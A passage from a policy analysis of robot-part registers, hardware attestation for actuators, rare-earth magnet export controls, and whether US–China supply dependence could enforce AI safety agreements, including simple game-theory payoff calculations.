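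Actuators would be somewhat harder to count and inspect than this comparison suggests. Many factory arms keep their motor electronics in a separate cabinet, so a treaty would have to define an actuator carefully, perhaps by its torque and weight. A state could also buy loose motors and gears and assemble the joints itself. Building 300,000 joints in a year, or more than 800 a day, would be a large operation, but any industrial country could set one up. By contrast, few could build an advanced chip plant, and none could easily hide one.

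The battery is the only one of these parts that a robot uses up. If a robot drains its pack four times a day and the pack lasts 1,000 charges, it needs a new one after about eight months. Cutting off replacement packs would therefore stop a fleet, unlike cutting off magnets. But the G1's pack is about the size of an electric bicycle's battery, and a competent workshop could build one from ordinary cells. From February 2027 the European Union will require a digital record for each new industrial battery above 2 kilowatt-hours, a threshold nearly five times the capacity of the G1's pack.

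The data-centre methods would be hard to apply to robots' onboard chips for two reasons. First, a robot needs little computing power. The basic G1 walks on a cheap Rockchip processor, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how people run finished AI models would be convincing only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant chips. Second, robots move and often work offline. Few armies would let a rival's servers time replies from their robots, since that would reveal roughly where the robots were.

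### Records and attestation for robot parts

Bethel and colleagues have proposed most of what an actuator register would need, though their aim is to let American laboratories and companies trust robots that contain foreign parts. They call for machine-readable lists of each robot's hardware and software, down to every subcomponent that runs code. Suppliers would sign their software updates cryptographically so that robots could reject altered ones. Hardware attestation would verify each part's identity.

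An actuator could prove its identity and software in much the same way as an AI chip. The factory would store a secret key in the actuator's processor and enter the matching public key in a register. An inspector would send the actuator a random number, and the actuator would sign it together with a digital fingerprint of its software. A correct reply would show that the processor was the registered one and was running approved software. The extra cost should be small, because an integrated actuator already has a processor to time its motor.

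With a register, inspectors would not have to check every joint. If 1% of the registered joints had gone missing, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The sample size barely depends on how many joints the register contains. But sampling finds only registered joints that have gone missing, not joints that a factory never registered. Owners would also have to hand in each broken joint before they could register a new one. Otherwise, they could falsely report failures and use the replacements in extra robots. If 2% of the joints in 100,000 robots failed each year, owners would replace 60,000 joints, enough for up to 2,000 extra robots.

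The bigger weakness is that the key identifies the electronics, not the motor and gears. A mechanic could replace the registered board with an ordinary motor controller, and the joint would still work but would not respond to inspectors' checks. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use them. They concede that it would be very difficult to build such a chip into a drone so that nobody could swap it out during a conflict. Designers could seal a joint's electronics in the same housing as its motor, which would make a swap slower and easier to detect, but inspectors would have to examine the robot in person to see the damage.

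Bethel and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no established way to certify robot components as safe and secure, wherever they come from. Attestation for actuators is therefore a reasonable engineering project, but it has no working example to copy. It would probably work against companies and smugglers sooner than against an army.

China has already begun to register whole robots. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有"身份证"* (2026) describes a new national standard that gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code. Sellers must register every humanoid sold or used in China. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must link the new part to the code and test the robot again. By June 2026 the system covered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, including everything Unitree makes. Officials want it mainly for settling who is liable after an accident, and the article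 does not mention military robots or foreign access. Still, the government has already collected much of the information it would need to declare its civilian humanoids to an outside party.

Arms control has usually relied on counting finished weapons. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had verification measures similar to those of nuclear agreements. The treaty limited tanks, aircraft and artillery but did not track the steel used to make them. Robots are easier to hide than tanks, so a similar treaty for robots would probably need both a count of declared robots and monitoring at the largest actuator factories.

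### Export licences as a register

China already collects much of the information that a magnet register would need. Its export licences name the final user and the purpose. Since June 2025 its producers have also had to report trading volumes and client names online, according to *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system*. The rules cover activities from mining through processing and recycling to domestic and foreign trade (SMM, *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1*, 2025), and they include ore that Chinese companies import (Trivium China, *Beijing builds out REE traceability system*, 2025). Beijing's attempts to track the trade go back at least to 2012, when it introduced special tax invoices for rare earths, according to Argus Media.

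These records would help China monitor other countries far more than they would help other countries monitor China. Chinese companies build around 90% of the world's humanoids, and they do not need export licences to get Chinese magnets. China's domestic tracing system could fill that gap, but its data goes to the country's industry ministry. Ordinary magnets and complete actuators can also be exported without a licence, so licence records do not cover them.

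Foreign companies would have little reason to trust the register, because the ministry that counts the magnets also decides who gets them, and its government uses those decisions in negotiations. S&P Global reports that Western industry groups complained of inconsistent licence approvals even after exports recovered in 2025. A buyer who fears a refusal has a motive to misstate what the magnets are for, which would make the records less accurate. CSET recommends avoiding a similar conflict of interest in chip tracking by having a certified third party run the servers.

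Beijing would have the same objection to an American register of chips. Ansari warns that location locks and remote off-switches would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, and that importers would resist. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could jointly set the rules for their chips, so that no state could change them alone.

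A register that both blocs might accept would work more like nuclear safeguards. Each side would declare its own robots and actuators, and an outside body would check them, with the right to visit at short notice. That right can go unused or disappear in a crisis. Baker and colleagues note that no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty allows them. After the 2025 military attacks on Iran, the IAEA lost access to most of the country's nuclear sites and warned that the longer it went without checking the declared stocks, the less assurance it could give about them (IAEA, 2025).

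## Would mutual dependence help or hinder safety agreements?

Inspectors can report that a state has broken an agreement but cannot punish it, so a safety agreement between the American and Chinese blocs would need a separate penalty for cheating. Trade between the blocs offers one. Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia's onboard computers and on precision parts from Japan and Germany, while foreign robot makers depend on Chinese magnets and motors. Either bloc could make its supplies conditional on how the other behaves on AI safety, a tactic negotiators call issue linkage. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has openly done so, and most arguments about it concern hypothetical scenarios.

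### Hostages on both sides

The case for linkage comes from nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared a stable balance of terror to the old custom of "the exchange of hostages". To make a distrustful rival believe a promise, a ruler would hand over people the rival could harm if he broke it. Long-range missiles let each superpower hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone. Schelling thought that enemies might have no other way to make a bargain when no court could enforce it.

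Oliver Williamson, another economist, extended the idea of exchanging hostages to business contracts in 1983. A company that builds equipment useful only for serving one customer puts its own money at risk, which makes its promise to keep serving that customer more believable. Williamson added that a good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but worth little to the side that holds it, because otherwise the holder may keep it for its own benefit. Robot parts make poor hostages by this standard. If Beijing withholds magnets, Chinese robot makers can win customers from foreign firms that run short. If Washington withholds chips, it protects its lead in AI. Each government therefore has reasons to cut off supplies even when the other has kept its promises.

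Xu (2026), in *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, argues that the two economies already restrain each other through "mutually assured economic pain". Xu, an economist at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, adds that the dependence must be balanced. Europe's reliance on Russian energy did not prevent the war in Ukraine, in Xu's view because it was concentrated in one sector, lopsided and easy to use as a weapon. Xu's conclusion suits Beijing, since China gains if its customers stop looking for other suppliers, but the condition is sensible. Trade in robot parts meets it poorly because it is concentrated in a few products, which makes it more like the gas trade than the broad web of factories and financial markets that Xu has in mind.

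Schelling's test was whether either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. Supply threats seem to pass, since a halt to magnet exports does not stop Washington from blocking chips. But a government that planned to break an agreement could buy two years' supply beforehand, so that retaliation would do little harm. Stockpiling is the closest equivalent to a disarming first strike, though it is slower and easier to see coming, particularly for Beijing, whose licensing office can refuse unusually large orders.

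Schelling argued that each side should be glad the other has missile submarines, because they are hard to find and a rival who feels safe has less reason to attack first. By the same logic, an American government that wanted Beijing to trust a safety agreement would leave Beijing some power to punish an American breach, but Washington is spending billions of dollars to remove that power.

Rivals have also cooperated without trade that either could threaten to cut off. American industry depended on the Soviet Union for hardly anything. Yet in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough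 to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The two countries later worked together to test ways of verifying nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods are among the safest subjects for American and Chinese researchers to work on together now.

### Supply as a reward

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes using supply mainly as a reward. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep outsiders from undermining the rules. Members would have access to advanced chips, and those that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. The proposal does not cover robot parts, but a similar bargain could. For example, Beijing could guarantee quick magnet licences to countries that register their walking robots, and Washington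 could guarantee a supply of onboard computers in return.

*Credible Commitments*, a University of California, San Diego text on bargaining, explains that a threat burdens the sender when it fails and a promise when it succeeds, because that is when each must be carried out. A promise of magnets would be unusually cheap for China to keep, since its factories earn money on every kilogram they export. Beijing would, however, give up the freedom to change its mind and some of the advantage its own robot makers enjoy. Buyers with a dependable supply would also have less reason to pay for plants elsewhere, so a promise of magnets should stay effective longer than a threat to withhold them.

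A promise of supply works only if the buyer believes it. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would in effect remove its mineral controls, but aerospace companies were still running out of yttrium months later. After that experience, a government would probably keep financing its own magnet plants whatever Beijing offered.

O'Keefe concedes that a member could collect the benefits and then leave. This problem is worse for robot parts than for chips, because chips become outdated within several years while the magnets in a delivered robot last for decades. A state that wanted only a fixed number of robots could comply until it had them. O'Keefe also accepts that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and remained outside. The scheme relies on the United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.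 No bloc has similar control over robot parts, because China makes the magnets and Japan and Germany make the best gears. A supply club for robots would have to include both China and the US-allied bloc from the start, so it could not be used to pressure either of them to join.

### Would scarce parts buy time?

Another argument for leaving the dependence in place is that scarce parts slow the build-up of robots and give governments time to set rules. This matters most to people who expect an industrial explosion, in which machines would increasingly build the factories that make more machines, and output would grow faster and faster. The research group Forethought set out this idea in 2025. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, two of its researchers, Davidson and MacAskill, discuss the case for an industrial base that doubles every week.

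Rare earth shortages would slow such growth only at a late stage. Alden estimates that ten million robots would use about 12% of the heavy rare earths sold in 2024, so roughly 83 million a year would use them all. The world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output would have to double twelve times before reaching that limit, and designers could postpone it further by using ferrite motors. An export ban could slow one bloc much earlier, but that delay would be political, and the government that imposed the ban could lift it at any time.

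The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps show what a delay would be worth. Two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, up to a top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the better of the two systems gets ahead of safety, both companies face a yearly risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

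In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Racing makes both companies' profits grow faster than pacing does, by

(m − g) × (α − β) per year

Here m is the top speed, g is the speed of safety research, α is how much a company gains from its own progress and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Pacing leaves both companies better off if the yearly risk of disaster is larger than this number. Suppose that m is 1, g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1. The extra growth is then 5% a year, so pacing is better if the yearly risk exceeds 5%. If shortages cut both companies' top speed to 0.7, pacing is better at any risk above 2%. A general slowdown can thus make restraint attractive to rivals who would otherwise prefer to race, though at intermediate levels of risk the full model allows either racing or restraint.

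The formula assumes that the shortage slows both sides, but a Chinese export restriction would not slow China, which has plenty of magnets and is speeding up. According to Cheung's *The Deployment Gap*, Beijing launched a programme in June 2026 to find more than 100 valuable uses for humanoids by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, which could let a country lead in building things with advanced AI even if another country developed it first. In that case, a magnet shortage would slow the side that was already behind in robots, and its government would probably refuse any limit on fleets until it had caught up.

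An agreed delay could apply to both blocs. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes one such proposal from AI 2040, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's plan for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Governments would auction a limited number of permits for new robots and computing power and pay the proceeds to their citizens. The limit would be public and would not depend on who controlled the magnets. But both governments would have to agree on the number of permits, and China, as the main builder of humanoids, would have the most to lose from a low one.

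### Leverage spent on other things

So far Beijing has used its minerals to gain relief from tariffs and technology restrictions. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* calls trade talks "the arms control of the 21st century". The German Marshall Fund expects Beijing to conclude that escalating to ease tensions worked, and to use its hold on magnets again if necessary.

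Some of this bargaining may have worked against safety. The Sun Malaysia's *Chips for rare earths is US-China circuit breaker* describes the disputed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip as a trade for continued supplies of rare earths. If that is right, China used its leverage to get more computing power, which does nothing to slow a race.

It is also hard to use one instrument for two purposes. If Beijing has already restricted magnets over tariffs, it has less left to withhold over a broken safety agreement. A factory manager in Ohio who hears nothing about a licence application for three months cannot tell whether the cause is a tariff dispute, an AI dispute or a slow official. A penalty works better when the target knows what prompted it and how to end it.

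Each use of this leverage also makes the other side try harder to escape it. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?*, argue that the truce of October 2025 rests on each side's power to hurt the other, and that recognising this drives both to become less vulnerable. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) likewise describes both sides rushing to loosen the other's hold. Treasury Secretary Bessent promised to end the dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, or by autumn 2027 at the latest. Announced plant schedules make that look several years too early for heat-resistant magnets. Kelly and Hirson report that China's leaders are increasingly confident of breaking the American hold on advanced chips over the next several years.

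Xu argues that governments should limit this separation, because a world split into two disconnected blocs would have fewer restraints on conflict. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a single government that stays dependent has to trust a rival that has recently used the dependence against it.

### Safety as a pretext

Beijing says its rare earth licences protect national security and meet its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. Outsiders often see a different motive. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* describes the rare earth cut-off as punishment for American chip restrictions, and Kelly and Hirson treat the tightening of May 2025 as a response to Washington's warning against using Huawei's chips. Washington's security rationale is open to similar doubt. It barred new foreign robots as an unacceptable security risk but still lets federal agencies buy them,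 and supporters of the ban praise it for creating a market for American manufacturers.

The stated security reasons can still be genuine. Samarium-cobalt magnets are used in missiles, and an intruder did gain access to thousands of robots in American homes. Governments often have several motives for one rule, so a fairer test is whether the rule changes when the danger does. Both governments do poorly on that test. Beijing suspended its October 2025 controls and Washington suspended its subsidiaries rule as part of a trade deal, although neither side's military plans had changed.

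This history would make it harder to use supply cuts to enforce a safety agreement. If Beijing stopped magnet exports and announced that an American laboratory had broken an AI agreement, many in Washington would first look for a commercial motive. If Washington proposed a limit on walking robots, Beijing could reasonably suspect an attempt to hold back an industry that China leads. One remedy would be to require an outside body to rule that a breach had occurred before either government could cut supplies. Neither government has agreed to such a body, and each would have to accept that the body might rule against it.

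### Military robots

Armies are interested in walking robots. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, collects writing by Chinese military researchers who want humanoids for street fighting, where the robots could draw fire away from soldiers. Some of these researchers expect single robots to achieve little and large groups to achieve much more. China displayed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia.

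Even a large force would not need many magnets. The table shows three scenarios with assumed fleet sizes, using 3.5 kilograms of magnet per humanoid and 20 grams per small drone (four motors with 5 grams each). It also uses the $80 a kilogram assumed earlier and the roughly 12,000 tonnes that factories outside China make in a year.

| Scenario | Magnets needed | Share of a year's output outside China | Cost |
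|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoids | 350 t | 3% | $28 million |
| 1 million humanoids | 3,500 t | 29% | $280 million |
| 5 million small drones | 100 t | 1% | $8 million |

A defence ministry could store the magnets for the first and third scenarios in one warehouse and outbid civilian buyers for them in a shortage. Stockpiling the dysprosium would be harder. Heat-resistant magnets for 100,000 humanoids would contain 10–15 tonnes of it, but an army would need to buy that amount only once.

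The Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials is a rough check on these figures. The department may buy the entire output of the 10X plant, up to 7,000 tonnes a year, which is twenty times what the first scenario needs. But Cheung describes the government as acting as an anchor customer to reduce uncertainty for the company, so the figure reflects industrial policy more than the magnet content of weapons. It also covers every kind of use, not just robots. The claim that military robots need few magnets therefore rests on the arithmetic above, and a much larger drone war or a heavier robot would change the result.

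Both armies are already partly protected from supply cuts. From January 2027 American defence contractors may not use Chinese magnets. The Chinese army has all the magnets it wants, and its simpler robots can run on Chinese processors. So if one side broke an agreement on military robots, a supply cut in response would mostly keep civilian machines out of warehouses and hospitals. Robot makers are too small to change defence policy by complaining, and a cut wide enough to close car plants would be an extreme response to a hidden battalion of robots. Supply threats are better suited to agreements on civilian robots, or on AI in general, than to the military understanding reached in Shenzhen. If one side broke a military agreement, the other would more likely respond by building more robots too.

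### When would a supply threat hold an agreement together?

Economists use repeated games, in which players meet again and respond to what happened before, to study agreements that no court can enforce. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the standard result that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and if others detect and punish cheating. The following scenario adds a supply cut-off to such a game, and all its payoffs are invented.

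- Each bloc earns 10 points a year while both keep a safety agreement.
- A bloc that secretly breaks it earns 16 points in that year, because it gets ahead.
- The other bloc finds out after a year. The agreement then ends for good, and each earns 8 points a year.
- The victim also cuts off supplies, which costs the cheater 1 point a year until it has found other suppliers.
- Each government values a point next year at 0.7 of a point now, because it is impatient and because a future leader may drop the agreement anyway.

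Cheating gains 6 points at once. Losing the agreement costs 2 points a year from the next year on:

2 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 2 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 4.7 points

If the end of the agreement were the only penalty, each bloc would cheat, because the loss of 4.7 points is less than the gain of 6. A cut-off that hurts for n years adds 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ points to the loss.

| Years the cut-off hurts | Loss from the cut-off | Total loss | Does the agreement hold? |
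|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5.4 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.9 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.6 | Yes |

In this scenario, the threat to cut off supplies works if replacing the supplier takes at least three years longer than stocks last. It has to work against both blocs, so the agreement would end if either one diversified its suppliers. For example, if China could replace American chips within a year while the United States still needed five years to replace Chinese magnets, the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it.

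The agreement would fail earlier than the table suggests. Suppose a cut-off in 2026 would hurt for four years, and each year new plants shorten that by one year. The table implies that the agreement would hold in 2026 and 2027 and fail in 2028. But in 2027 both governments would know that the agreement was about to end, so cheating would lose each of them only the 1.5 points from the cut-off and gain them 6. Both would therefore cheat in 2027 and, expecting that, in 2026. The agreement could survive if nobody knew when the threat would stop working, but with these payoffs the chance of it stopping in any one year would have to stay below about 3%.

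Countries are also tempted to use an advantage early if they expect to lose it. The Hudson Institute urges Washington and its allies to restrict exports of ball screws and sensors to Chinese robot makers, partly because "time is limited" before China makes its own. This is sound advice if the only goal is to slow China down, but the allies could then no longer threaten to withhold the same parts if China broke a later agreement.

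In the game, early detection also strengthens an agreement more than a longer cut-off does. If a cheater could hide for two years instead of one, it would gain 10.2 points, while even a permanent cut-off would bring its total loss to only 4.9. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in their model, where hidden progress lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The value of the agreement itself matters just as much. If each bloc valued it at 3 points a year instead of 2, each would lose 7 points if it ended, and neither would need any supply threat to stay in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI treaty is more stable the less a party improves its chance of winning the race by leaving first, and the more the treaty reduces the chance of catastrophe. Fear can quickly raise the value of an agreement.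 Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* suggests that AI models able to find and exploit software flaws by themselves are pushing Washington and Beijing towards a common approach. It also warns that these models are prompting calls for tighter American controls, and that Beijing is ready to retaliate through its hold on critical inputs. Supply threats matter most when both sides are worried, but not quite enough to keep the agreement without them.

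The scenario assumes that the victim carries out its threat. Once the agreement has collapsed, cutting off supplies only loses the victim sales, so it would need another reason to do so, such as winning the agreement back. Even a small chance of that could be enough. If the cut-off cost the victim 0.1 points a year for three years, a 15% chance of restoring the agreement for a single year would make up for the loss. False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because a government that cuts off supplies over a breach that never happened has itself broken the agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* leaves this as an open problem.

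Governments could also deliberately create new hostages. Under Kokotajlo's plan, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could use kill switches to destroy the computing power that the other had built since the deal began. The amount at stake would start at zero and grow every year, whereas China's hold on magnets is strong now and will weaken. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal as technology and relative power change. The kill switches are meant to provide that reason, but they could not do so in the first years, when there would be little to destroy.

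Reliable off-switches still need research. Dependence on magnets and chips might support safety agreements in the meantime, if it lasts long enough, but robot makers outside China could have enough heat-resistant magnets for 100,000 machines a year by around 2030.
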